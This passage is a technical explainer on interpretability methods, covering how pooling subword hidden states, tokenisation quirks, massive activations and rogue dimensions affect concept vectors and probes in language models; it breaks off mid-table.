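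Kaplan and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this question. They added multi-token words to Llama 2 7B's vocabulary as single new tokens, and made each new vector either from the hidden state at the word's last piece or by averaging the pieces' vectors from before the first layer, when the model had not yet combined them. On Wikipedia text, the model correctly predicted 17.1 per cent of the new tokens with the first method and 7.1 per cent with the second. On Arabic Wikipedia, the figures were 40.2 and 11.7 per cent. The result shows that averaging raw pieces works poorly, but averages from a middle layer could do much better.

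The last token's hidden state isn't always a better choice than an average. When "advanced" is split into "advance" + "d", the last state fails to represent "advanced", while the state before it represents "advance", a complete word with a closely related meaning. An average would include that earlier state and so might be better than the last state alone, although Busigin and Pinter didn't test averages.

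Another problem with using the last piece is that the model also uses that piece's state to predict the next token. In Kaplan and colleagues' test with forced splits, the state's match with the original word peaked around layer 15 and then declined, possibly because the state had begun to represent what comes next. A late-layer vector read at the end of "phishing" might partly represent "attack" or "email". Averaging doesn't solve this, because the model predicts the next token at every position, and at "ph" it may be predicting "ish" or "oto". For both methods, a middle layer looks safer than a very early or very late one.

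### The best rule depends on the task and the language

Several studies have compared rules for merging the pieces of a word, mostly in encoder models, where every piece can draw on the whole sentence. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, tested nine rules on two multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. Small classifiers had to identify grammatical features, parts of speech and named entities in nine languages. These are some of the scores for mBERT, in per cent:

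| Task | First piece | Last piece | Mean | Best of the nine rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case of Finnish nouns | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 | 93.9 (learned weights) |
| Gender of Czech adjectives | 41.5 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 77.1 (last piece) |
| Korean parts of speech | 84.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 94.5 (small recurrent network) |
| English named entities | 91.0 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 91.3 (two rules tied) |

Finnish and Czech mark case and gender at the ends of words, so it makes sense that the first piece does badly there. The mean comes close to the best rule in three of these rows but is 14 points behind in the Czech row. Most of these tasks test grammar, though, and a rule that preserves a Czech ending might preserve the wrong information for a concept vector. Ács and colleagues recommend trying at least three rules, especially in languages other than English.

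The choice matters more when a classifier has to work in a language it wasn't trained on. Agarwal, Fincke and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (a different Agarwal from the one behind *PoolBench*), trained classifiers to find words for events, such as attacks, in English text. XLM-RoBERTa splits "attacked" into "attack" and "ed", so the first piece carries most of the meaning. The Arabic for "and he attacked" is one word, which the tokeniser splits into "and" and "he attacked", so there the last piece matters more. On one Arabic dataset the first piece scored 42.0, the mean 44.3, the last piece 53.3 and learned weights 58.0. On a Korean dataset the order was reversed, with 65.4 for the first piece, 52.9 for the mean and 40.4 for the last. (The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale up to 100.)

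When Agarwal and colleagues trained and tested in the same language, the gap between the best and worst rules shrank to 2.5 points in Arabic and 3.3 in Korean. A classifier can presumably learn to make up for a poor rule if its training data contains the same kinds of splits. Cosine similarity has no training step, so comparing the vectors of an English and an Arabic name this way is probably closer to the cross-language case.

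The experiment in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, 2024) comes closest to how researchers use concept vectors. It compared cosine similarities between English words with similarities from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. For pairs of single-meaning nouns that were both split into pieces, BERT's rank correlation with WordNet was 0.43 using the average of the pieces and 0.26 using only the longest piece. This supports averaging the pieces rather than discarding some. However, the experiment didn't test using only the last piece, and in BERT even the first piece's hidden state can carry information from the rest of the word.

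### The same word can have different tokens

Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that such a tokeniser always produces the same tokens for the same text, although many other token sequences would spell it too. But a small change in the text can change the tokens, and therefore how many hidden states are averaged.

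**Leading spaces.** The space before a word is usually part of its first token. The word "phishing" can therefore have different tokens after a space than at the start of a line or after an opening quotation mark. Some tokenisers produce a token that contains only a start-of-word marker. Ács and colleagues found such a token at the start of 92.9 per cent of Japanese words in XLM-RoBERTa. If the word had only one other token, the marker's hidden state would make up half of the average.

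Feucht and colleagues report that Llama 2's tokeniser splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. Putting a list of names into lower case can therefore double the number of tokens in some of them. This changes how many states are averaged for those names, but it doesn't change the number used in a recipe like Lindsey's, which reads a single state.

Plurals and other endings can change how a word is split. If the tokeniser separates the "s" of a plural, the last-token state is the one at "s", and the average includes a state that the singular doesn't have. Garí Soler and colleagues avoided this in their main dataset by using only sentences that contain the dictionary form of a word, so each word was split the same way every time.

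Kaplan and colleagues swapped, deleted or inserted a letter in words that normally have one token. About 40 per cent of the misspelled words still led to a state that matched the original word, compared with more than 80 per cent when they split the word without misspelling it. Misspelled mentions may therefore add mostly noise to a concept vector. They still belong in the test data if the vector has to detect phishing in real emails, many of which contain misspellings.

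The real words that Kaplan and colleagues' classifier mistook for nonwords were often rare and complex, such as "Unitarianism". Names of malware families or chemical compounds could have the same problem. If a model doesn't form a whole-word representation for such a name, neither the last token's hidden state nor the average over the name's tokens can provide one, and a short description of the concept may give a better vector.

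Some studies split the same text into different tokens to measure how much the split matters. In English, it seems to matter surprisingly little. According to Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, *Broken Tokens?* found that models trained to follow instructions still did well on a range of English tasks when given non-standard tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi tested models on six tasks across 27 languages. When the same prompts were tokenised randomly, scores fell by an average of 23.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4 per cent for Qwen3 8B and 9.9 per cent for Gemma 3 12B.

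Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one task with tokenisations of nearly the same length as the standard one, because random tokenisations are usually longer and length alone might have caused the drop. Most of the drop remained. They also represented each sentence by its last token's final hidden state and searched for the sentence's translation by cosine similarity. Accuracy fell in all three models when the same sentences were tokenised differently. These experiments used token sequences that almost never appear in the models' training data. Capitalising or pluralising a name produces a standard sequence, so the effect on a concept vector is probably smaller, at least in English.

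### When the span is wrong

Researchers can also average over the wrong tokens. This can easily happen if they tokenise the name on its own, count its tokens, and then look for the same number in a sentence where a leading space has changed the split. A chat template can cause a similar mistake by shifting every token's position.

One extra token affects the average more when the name is short. If a span has n correct tokens and one wrong one, the wrong token has a weight of 1/(n + 1), which is half for a one-token name and a fifth for a four-token name. Common words are therefore the most vulnerable, because they tend to have only one token.

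The effect of a wrong span also depends on which end is wrong. If the span leaves out the first piece of "phishing", the hidden state at the last piece still contains information about the first. If it leaves out the last piece, the average contains only states that the model computed before the word was complete. An extra token after the name, such as "attack", adds a state that mixes the concept with another word, while an extra token before it, such as "the", adds a state computed before the name appeared.

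Feucht and colleagues developed a score that could in principle detect such errors. It rises when information about tokens inside a span disappears over the early layers, and falls when information about tokens just outside the span disappears. Selecting only the last two pieces of "Calgary" lowers the score, for example, because the model loses information about the omitted "Cal" at the next piece. But when they used the score to find words, their method recovered less than 2 per cent of the multi-token words in the test documents for Llama 2 7B, so it isn't yet a practical check. Converting the selected tokens back into text and comparing the result with the name is simpler and more reliable. Schiekiera and colleagues' character-overlap rule also handles leading spaces.

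### Why longer names look more alike

Even with correct spans, averaging can make long names look more similar than short ones. Suppose that the state at each token is

h_t = g + e_t

where g is a part that all tokens of all names share and e_t is specific to the token. Let g have a squared length of 1 and each e_t a squared length of 3, and assume that the specific parts are independent and zero on average. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such parts are nearly at right angles to one another and to g.

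Averaging n tokens leaves g unchanged, but the specific parts partly cancel, and their average has an expected squared length of 3/n. The averaged vector therefore has a squared length of about 1 + 3/n. For two names with different tokens, the expected dot product is 1, because only g is common to both. If the names have n and m tokens, their cosine similarity is about

1 / √[ (1 + 3/n)(1 + 3/m) ]

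This gives 1/4 = 0.25 for two one-token names, about 0.38 for a one-token name and a four-token name, and 1/1.75 ≈ 0.57 for two four-token names. The calculation does not use the names' meanings. A researcher who found a similarity of 0.57 between two rare technical terms and 0.25 between two everyday words might conclude that the technical terms are related, when the difference comes only from the number of tokens.

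Assuming independence exaggerates the effect. If the specific parts within a name have a correlation of 0.5, their average over four tokens has a squared length of 1.875 instead of 0.75, and the similarity of two four-token names falls to about 0.35, which is still higher than the 0.25 for two single-token names.

Subtracting a baseline removes the effect if it removes all of g. If half of g remains, with a squared length of 0.25, the similarity is about 0.08 for two one-token names and 0.25 for two four-token names. Part of g may well remain if the baseline consists of everyday one-token words, because pieces from the middle or end of a word probably share features that whole words lack.

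Garí Soler and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. With averaged BERT states, pairs of split words had clearly higher similarities than pairs of intact words, although WordNet similarities were distributed the same way in both groups. They suggest that pieces from inside words have similar vectors because they occur in similar positions.

But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared in CharacterBERT, which builds one vector per word from its letters and so has no pieces to average. The words that BERT's tokeniser splits tend to be rarer, and rare words may have similar vectors for other reasons. Pairs of one split and one intact word also tended to have the lowest similarities, whereas the calculation puts them in between. This would make sense if the part that split words share differs somewhat from the part that intact words share.

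Their results for XLNet, another model they tested, show how this can distort a comparison. For verbs with several meanings, averaging matched WordNet better than the longest piece did when both words were split (0.34 against 0.31) and when only one was (0.35 against 0.32). But when they pooled all the pairs, the longest piece did better (0.33 against 0.29). Averaging may rank pairs well within each group but put the groups on different scales. They also chose the best layer separately for each group, which may account for some of the difference.

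### Controls for token count

The simplest control is to compare names, and choose baseline words, with the same number of tokens. If this leaves too few names, a researcher can measure the similarity of many unrelated pairs with the same token counts as the pair of interest and report how far that pair lies above them. In the example above, a similarity of 0.60 between two four-token names would be only 0.03 above the value for unrelated four-token names, while 0.40 between two one-token names would be 0.15 above the value for unrelated one-token names. Token counts also need to be matched when the names in a set of harmful requests tend to be longer than those in the benign set.

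Computing the last-token vector alongside the average also helps. That vector always comes from one state, so averaging can't raise its similarity to others. If two names have similar averages but dissimilar last-token vectors, they may share a first token or just be long. If the last-token vector gives the unexpected result instead, the last token may be ambiguous, like the "d" in "advance" + "d". Inserting that token's state into a prompt that asks the model to repeat the word, as Kaplan and colleagues did, can help check this.

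A more direct test is to split a one-token name artificially and compute its average again. The text is the same, so any change in the average's similarity to those of other names must come from the split. Repeating this with several random splits per name gives an estimate of how much the similarity typically rises with each extra token. The estimate is probably too high for names that the tokeniser always splits, because the model has seen their standard pieces in training but has rarely seen the artificial ones. If a tokeniser always splits a name such as "ransomware", it has no single token for that name, so the reverse test is impossible without modifying the tokeniser.

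## What information does the average discard?

Matching token counts makes averages easier to compare, but it doesn't recover the information that averaging removes. Many different sequences of hidden states have the same average. They can differ in how strongly the concept appears at a particular token, which features occur together, and the order of the states. The average also gives long vectors more influence than short ones, so a single token with an unusually long vector can determine most of the average.

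### A strong signal at one token

Suppose a probe gives each of five tokens a score for phishing. In one text the scores are (0, 0, 10, 0, 0), perhaps because it contains one unmistakable mention of phishing. In another they are (2, 2, 2, 2, 2), perhaps because the whole text is vaguely about email. Both sets average 2, so the average doesn't distinguish the texts, but the highest score does (10 against 2), and so does the variance (16 against 0).

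Averaging the hidden states before scoring them doesn't help if the probe is linear, because the score of the average state v then equals the average of the scores, as noted earlier:

w·v + b = w·[ (1/n) Σ h_t ] + b = (1/n) Σ (w·h_t + b)

The second step works because a dot product distributes over a sum and the average of n copies of b is b. This probe therefore can't separate the two texts. A different linear probe could separate them only if their averages differ in some other direction. They almost certainly do, because the space has thousands of dimensions, but the difference isn't necessarily due to the concept.

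The identity fails for the maximum, since the highest score in the first text is 10 but its average state scores 2. It also fails if a logistic function maps each score s to 1/(1 + e^(5−s)) before averaging. This function maps 10 to 0.993, 0 to 0.007 and 2 to 0.047, so the first text averages 0.204 and the second 0.047. Applying the function to the average state's score gives 0.047 for both texts.

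Max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate separately, so the pooled vector can score higher than any single token. Suppose one coordinate stands for email and the other for deception, and two tokens have the states (4, 0) and (0, 4). With weights (0.5, 0.5), each token scores 2, but the max-pooled vector (4, 4) scores 4. It looks like deceptive email, although neither token does. Still, max pooling worked best in two of the three tasks where Hazenoot and colleagues compared it with averaging and last-token reading. They suggest that it is better at capturing a few strong signals but warn that it is more sensitive to outliers.

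Averaging dilutes a high score on a single token, just as it dilutes a short name in a long passage. If one token scores 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 5 for a two-token name and 0.025 for a 400-token passage. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) describes the same effect for sentences, where each sentence's weight is the sum of its tokens' weights.

### Evidence from the highest-scoring tokens

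In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of a text or image give reliable evidence for a concept. Their datasets mark which tokens belong to a concept (for images, a token is a small patch). They scored each token by the dot product of its hidden state with a concept vector, and found that most marked tokens were hard to distinguish from tokens unrelated to the concept. In one image dataset, OpenSurfaces, only about 40 per cent of marked tokens scored above the 98th percentile of unrelated tokens, even at the best layers. But most images that contained a concept had at least one token above that level.

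Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens with extremely high scores SuperActivators. Their detector predicts that a concept is present if the highest token score exceeds a threshold. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for Llama 3.2 11B Vision. The "whole-sample state" is a single vector that represents the entire text or image.

| Dataset | Last token | Mean of tokens | Whole-sample state | Asking the model | Highest token |
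|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| COCO (images) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The highest token beats the mean by 13 to 18 points in these rows. The comparison looks fair because Goldberg and colleagues chose the best layer and cut-off for every vector-based method on separate validation data.

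The maximum could have performed best even if the evidence were spread over many tokens, so they also varied the threshold. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5 to 10 per cent of marked tokens exceeded it. Lowering it further made detection worse because it let in too many unrelated tokens. A detector fixed at 10 per cent beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets. In most samples, fewer than one in five marked tokens qualified as a SuperActivator, according to the project's summary on DebugML.

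Their explanation involves attention heads that detect a concept and write it back into the residual stream. A token that already scores high attends more to other high-scoring tokens, so it receives a larger update. They prove that, for an idealised head of this kind, the gap between any two tokens' scores grows from one layer to the next, and that gaps at the top grow fastest if the scores are already skewed upwards. With enough layers, attention would concentrate on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences would shrink again, but real models seem to have too few layers for that to happen. The theory doesn't explain where the initial skew comes from.

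The method needs labelled data to set the threshold, and the best threshold varies between concepts for unclear reasons. When the concept vectors came from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe each hidden state with a few active features, the amount of the tail used made little difference. With a fixed threshold, any rule based on the maximum also gives more false alarms on longer texts. If an unrelated token has a 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, and tokens are independent, a 10-token text gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time and a 400-token text 33 per cent. Long benign texts would need a higher threshold than short ones.

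These findings are not evidence against building a concept vector by averaging. Some of the concept vectors in the study were averages, and using the highest token score helped with those too. A researcher can average the hidden states over a name's tokens to get the vector, then use the highest-scoring token to detect the concept in a new text.

### Features that occur together

The average also loses information about which features occur at the same token. Suppose the email and deception coordinates are (2, 2) and (0, 0) at the two tokens of one text, and (2, 0) and (0, 2) at the two tokens of another. Both texts average to (1, 1), but only the first has a token that combines email with deception. If we multiply the two coordinates at each token and then average the products, we get 2 for the first text and 0 for the second.

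Covariance pooling keeps averages of products like these. The method comes from Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (2026), which concerns models of DNA sequences. With D numbers in each hidden state, a full table of products would have D² entries, or about 16.8 million for D = 4,096. The method therefore first uses two trained matrices, L and R, to reduce each state to k numbers in two different ways:

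C = (1/n) Σ (Lᵀh_t)(Rᵀh_t)ᵀ

Each of the k² entries of C is the product of one feature from L and one from R, averaged over all tokens. When the two features are the same, the entry is an average of squares, which is 20 for the scores (0, 0, 10, 0, 0) and 4 for (2, 2, 2, 2, 2). Covariance pooling can therefore detect peaks as well as combinations. Like the mean, it ignores the order of the states.

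Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on a model's hidden states to predict whether its forecasts would prove correct. The model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, answers questions about future events from news articles and states how confident it is. The probes used mean pooling, covariance pooling or attention pooling, which learns a weight for each token. The covariance probe had k = 64, so it also reduced the text to 4,096 numbers.

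The covariance probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 against 0.093. This error measures the gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, so a forecaster that is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims 70 per cent confidence has an error of zero. The probe was no better than the stated confidence at ranking correct forecasts above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758.

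Those figures compare the probe with the model's self-reports, so they don't isolate the benefit of covariance over a mean. The comparison is more direct on a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, where the best covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.790 and the mean-pooled probe 0.768, although the two used different layers and training schedules. The mean-pooled probe already cut the calibration error from 0.287 to 0.054. On a third model, GLM-4.5-Air, attention pooling ranked forecasts best. Covariance pooling therefore seems to improve on a mean, but only modestly in these tests.

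Covariance pooling would probably give a smaller gain for a name. Sarfati and colleagues pooled over long prompts and the model's reasoning, which gives thousands of tokens whose features can vary together. With a two-token name, each entry in the table of products would come from only two products. Covariance pooling also needs labelled examples to train L and R, and a researcher can't add the resulting table to a hidden state for steering.

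### Word order

An average doesn't depend on the order of the vectors in it. Suppose each word has one fixed vector, (1, 3) for "black" and (5, 1) for "hole". Then "black hole" and "hole black" both average to (3, 2), and the average doesn't show which phrase it came from. The same is true of GPT-2's vectors just before the first layer. GPT-2 adds a separate vector for each position, but both phrases contain the same two words and the same two position vectors, so their averages are equal.

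In later layers, word order can affect the average because attention has already combined each word with the ones before it. The state at "hole" can reflect "black" in "black hole" but not in "hole black", where the state at "black" can reflect "hole" instead. For example, the states might be (1, 3) and (3, 9) for "black hole", which average to (2, 6), and (5, 1) and (3, 3) for "hole black", which average to (4, 2).

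Changing the order of the hidden states after the model has computed them never changes their average, but changing the order of the words in the input usually does, though probably less in the early layers. The average may therefore preserve the effect of word order without revealing the order itself. For example, the average for "black hole" can represent the astronomical object, even though nobody could tell from it which of the two hidden states came first.

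### One token can outweigh all the others

Each hidden state affects the average in proportion to its length. The mean of (100, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1) is about (33.3, 0.67). Its cosine similarity with (0, 1) is only 0.02, although two of the three states point in that direction. Scaling each state to length 1 before averaging gives (0.33, 0.67), which raises the similarity to 0.89.

Differences of this size are common in language models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found values of about 2,600 and 1,500 in a hidden layer of Llama 2 7B where the median magnitude was 0.2. These massive activations occur in only two of the 4,096 coordinates and at two tokens, the first token of the text and the first full stop or newline. They appear at layer 2 and persist until layer 30 of 32. Someone who avoids very early and very late layers, which makes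 sense for other reasons, will therefore choose a layer that has them.

Massive activations contain hardly any information about a particular text. Across 100 texts, the largest one in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. The model's accuracy on five tasks stayed at 69 per cent when Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages, but fell to 37 per cent when they set the activations to zero. The activations seem to serve as constants that the model needs in order to work but that carry no information about phishing.

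Which tokens have them depends on the model:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | Llama 2 13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and first full stop or newline | Llama 2 7B |
| First token, punctuation and some words such as "and", "from" and "of" | Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B, Phi-2 |

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026; a different Sun) explains why the first token is so often affected. The first token has nothing earlier to attend to, so attention transforms it in the same way in every text. This pushes its state towards a direction that an early feed-forward network greatly amplifies. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98 per cent of vocabulary entries developed massive activations when placed first. In Llama 2 7B, the states of affected tokens then had cosine similarities close to 1 with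 one another, even if they had differed before.

This is a good reason not to give a model a concept's name with no text before it. The first token of "phishing" might then have almost the same hidden state as the first token of "granite". Many tokenisers avoid this by putting a special start token at the beginning. Qwen3-4B has no such token, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that one of its ordinary input tokens develops massive activations instead. *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral 7B's massive activations, unusually, appear at the first full stop if there is no start token, and at the start token if there is one.

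### When a short span avoids the problem

An average over only the name's tokens usually leaves out the tokens with massive activations, provided that some text comes before the name, as in the prompt "Here is a word: c". The main risk is a name that contains a word or punctuation mark with massive activations. For example, "denial of service" contains "of", which can have them in models such as Mixtral 8x7B, mostly near the beginning of a text. The state at "of" could then be so large that "denial" and "service" contribute almost nothing to the average.

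A single very long hidden state, such as the start token's, is much more likely to dominate an average taken over a whole passage. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the start token's state becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer in the middle layers of several models. It also proves that one sufficiently long state forces all of a text's hidden states, taken as a set, to lie close to a single direction. Suppose that the start token's state is 1,000 times as long as each of the other 399 states in a passage, and that those 399 all point in the same direction, at a right angle to it. The start token then contributes about 2.5 times as much to the average as the other 399 tokens combined, so the average's cosine similarity with their shared direction is only 0.37.

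Subtracting a baseline may not fully remove the start token's state, because the token's weight in the average depends on the length of the text. A prompt's fixed wording can leave a trace for the same reason. In Llama 2 7B, a value of 2,557 in one coordinate of the start token's state contributes 6.4 to the average of a 400-token text and 5.1 to that of a 500-token text. The difference of 1.3 is more than six times the median magnitude of a single activation. For prompts of 10 and 12 tokens, the difference would be about 43. Recipes that average over every token of a short prompt, as *Detecting the Disturbance* does, could have this problem if they include the start token.

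Leaving out the start token is an easy improvement, but in Llama 2 7B the first full stop would still be in the average. A more general approach is to exclude any token whose state is at least, say, ten times as long as the median. Scaling every state to length 1 also works, but it discards real differences in length too. Researchers need to use the same method for the concept and baseline averages.

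Newer models may need less correction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several 7B models that differed in how they rescale vectors between layers. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard design and 520 in one with an extra rescaling step, and the second model predicted text slightly better. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate, fixed for each model, controls whether a token develops massive activations. Checking this coordinate might eventually identify affected tokens in advance, but measuring vector lengths is simpler.

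### A few coordinates can determine cosine similarity

Some coordinates are large at nearly every token, so choosing the right tokens doesn't help with them. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call these rogue dimensions. They differ from massive activations, which affect very few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues looked for coordinates with large values across many tokens and found 10 in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B. None of these had massive activations.

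Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, whose hidden states have 768 coordinates. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for at least 99 per cent of the average similarity between random words. This suggests that hidden states tend to point in a similar direction, as Ethayarajh had described two years earlier, largely because of a handful of coordinates.

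Rogue dimensions also affect which words look most alike. In the second-to-last layer of BERT, the similarities computed after removing one coordinate explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in the original ones. But when Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero while the models ran, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. Two concept vectors can therefore look similar because of a coordinate that hardly affects the model's output.

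Subtracting a baseline removes a coordinate's average but not its unusually large variation, so it only partly solves the problem. Suppose two concept vectors are (50, 1) and (50, −1) after subtraction, and the two coordinates have standard deviations of 50 and 1 across words. The vectors' cosine similarity is 0.999. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

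Standardising the hidden states, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests. The models they tested are small and old by current standards, so a researcher using a newer one should check whether removing the three or five most influential coordinates changes the results. If it does, the original similarities are weak evidence about the concepts.

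### Which losses matter for each use

For detection, the loss of peaks matters most, especially if the concept takes up a small part of a long text. Using the highest token score instead of the average preserves the peak, but massive activations can distort that score. If a concept vector has even a small component along an affected coordinate, the start token could get the highest score in every text and hide a real peak elsewhere. The detector therefore has to ignore such tokens, even if the researcher built the concept vector from a span that excludes them.

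Averaging weakens a signal concentrated in one token, but this matters less when names are compared by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. If one of five tokens carries the concept and subtracting a baseline removes everything else, the average is a fifth as long as that token's vector but has the same direction. In practice some noise remains, and it changes the direction of a shorter vector more. The larger danger is that a few long hidden states or rogue dimensions determine the average's direction. Averaging also discards token order, which matters mainly for names whose meaning depends on it, and hidden states from a layer that has already combined the words can preserve that meaning.

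Steering depends on both the direction and the length of the vector. Researchers often add the same vector at every position, so they couldn't reproduce a pattern of peaks across tokens even if the average kept it. But averaging states that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. If four states have length 10 and are at right angles to one another, their average has length 5, so a steering strength of 4 adds a vector of length 20, rather than the 40 it would add for a one-token name whose state has length 10. Scaling the vectors to a common length prevents this, but it doesn't correct a direction distorted by massive activations. In that case, most of what the researcher adds is a constant unrelated to the concept.

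## How much does the surrounding text change the vector?

In a decoder-only model, text that comes after a concept's name has no effect on the name's hidden states. For example, the requests "Explain phishing so that I can train my staff" and "Explain phishing so that I can rob my neighbour" differ only after "phishing", so the hidden states at that word are identical at every layer, and so is their average. No probe, similarity measure or baseline can use that average to tell the two requests apart.

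This follows from the update rule given earlier, in which each layer computes the state at a position only from the previous layer's states up to that position. Before the first layer, the vector at each position depends only on the token and, in some models, on its place in the text. The two requests have the same tokens in the same places through "can", so their states up to that point start out equal and remain equal after every layer. The states can first differ at "train" and "rob".

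The model can still answer the two requests differently, because the hidden states at later tokens can combine "phishing" with the purpose. To find out whether the model represents the purpose, a researcher has to examine the states at those later tokens.

The identity is also useful for checking code. If a researcher writes 500 pairs of requests like these, the difference in means at the name should be the zero vector, and a probe trained on the same states should have an AUROC of 0.5. Any other result suggests a mistake, such as a span that includes a token from the purpose.

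If the purpose comes first, as in "So that I can rob my neighbour, explain phishing", it can affect the hidden states at "phishing". The averages for the two requests will then almost certainly differ, but the difference may have little to do with harm. It could arise only because one request mentions a neighbour and the other mentions staff.

An experiment by Lindsey shows that earlier text can leave such a trace even on unrelated words. He told Claude models to write a particular sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and compared the hidden states at the sentence's tokens with the vector for that word. In certain layers, the similarity was above baseline. It was lower when he told the models not to think about the word, but still above baseline. An assurance that a request has nothing to do with crime might therefore also make the hidden states at the words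 that follow more similar to the vector for crime.

### Exceptions

The argument holds only if the tokens are the same. The same name can be tokenized differently when an ending or punctuation mark is attached to it, so researchers should compare the tokens before assuming that the states match.

Rounding can also cause small differences. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend slightly on the order in which the chip adds the numbers, and that order can change with the length of the text or with what else the chip is processing. Two states that are equal in theory may then differ in their last digits. This rarely matters unless a researcher subtracts one from the other and scales the result to length 1, which would make rounding error look like a concept vector. Researchers can avoid this by checking the length of the difference before scaling it.

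The largest exception is bidirectional models, in which every token can draw on the whole text. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, studied one of these, RoBERTa, using sentences that readers tend to misread at first. (A well-known example is "The old man the boats", where "man" is a verb.) They gave the model the first word, then the first two words, and so on, and recorded how a chosen token's vector moved with each addition. A classifier trained on these movements distinguished the misleading sentences from clear versions almost perfectly. The signal was present in the movements of the first word alone, whose vector wouldn't move at all in a decoder-only model.

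Some models that turn text into vectors for search started out as decoder-only models, and their developers then removed the restriction that kept tokens from attending to later ones. The original model's name doesn't show whether later text can affect a hidden state in these models.

### How earlier text changes a word's state

Earlier text has no effect on a word's vector before the first layer, but it can affect every state after that. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) uses this difference in predicting Llama 3.1 8B's vectors from readers' brain activity. Information about the story so far can help predict the vectors at layer 20, but not those before the first layer.

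Earlier text can change a token's hidden state in several ways. It can indicate which sense of a word is meant, as "river" does before "bank". It can set a topic, so that the state for "attack" differs between a paragraph about email and one about chess. It can also determine whether a word such as "book" is a noun or a verb.

The name's position in the text also affects the vector, though probably less than the surrounding words do. The two effects are hard to separate, because inserting a sentence before the name both changes its position and gives the model more text to attend to when processing it.

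A chat template or system prompt can shift the hidden states even when it is the same for every request, so a concept vector made from plain text may poorly match states read during a chat. The baseline words need the same template as the concept.

### How large the changes are

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), Ethayarajh measured a word's "self-similarity", the average cosine similarity between its vectors in different sentences. A value of 1 means context has no effect. Because hidden states share a large offset, he subtracted the average similarity between randomly chosen words. For example, if a word's self-similarity is 0.95 and random words have an average similarity of 0.99, the word's own occurrences are less alike than unrelated words are.

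On average, this adjusted self-similarity was lower in higher layers of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and in GPT-2's last layer it was close to its minimum. The words whose vectors varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which don't have several distinct meanings. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of contexts in which a word appears affects its vectors more than the number of its meanings does. This fits his finding that a single vector per word explains very little of the variance in that word's vectors.

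Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, found a similar pattern in ten models, eight of them decoder-only. They put 800 words into the same 128 sentence templates and measured how similar each word's hidden states were across the templates. They also measured how informative each word was by putting it into 150 questions and checking how far the model's answers differed from the average for all words. In most models and layers, the hidden states of more informative words varied less across the templates. The more informative words tended to be specific or rare, such as "Newton", while vague or frequent words varied more with context.

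By this pattern, the vector for "phishing" should vary less than the vectors for "attack" or "link", although Cho and colleagues' results are averages over many words. The pattern held when they used only two-token words, so it isn't just an effect of rare words having more tokens. It also held when they removed ungrammatical sentences and rechecked some of the models. In the decoder-only models, only the text before the blank in a template could affect the vector, so the amount of context depended on where the blank was.

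Earlier words don't affect all later words equally. Cho and colleagues placed pairs of words in sequence, copied the second word's state into other prompts, and measured how much the model's answers changed. Male names changed the state of "he" more than "she", and plural nouns changed "are" more than "is". A purpose stated before "phishing" may likewise affect some later words more than others, and "phishing" itself may not be among the most affected.

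### Two meanings of one word, layer by layer

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the hidden states of words such as "bank" in sentences that use them in different senses. It reports cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). The GPT-2 figures are means and the others are medians.

| Comparison | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
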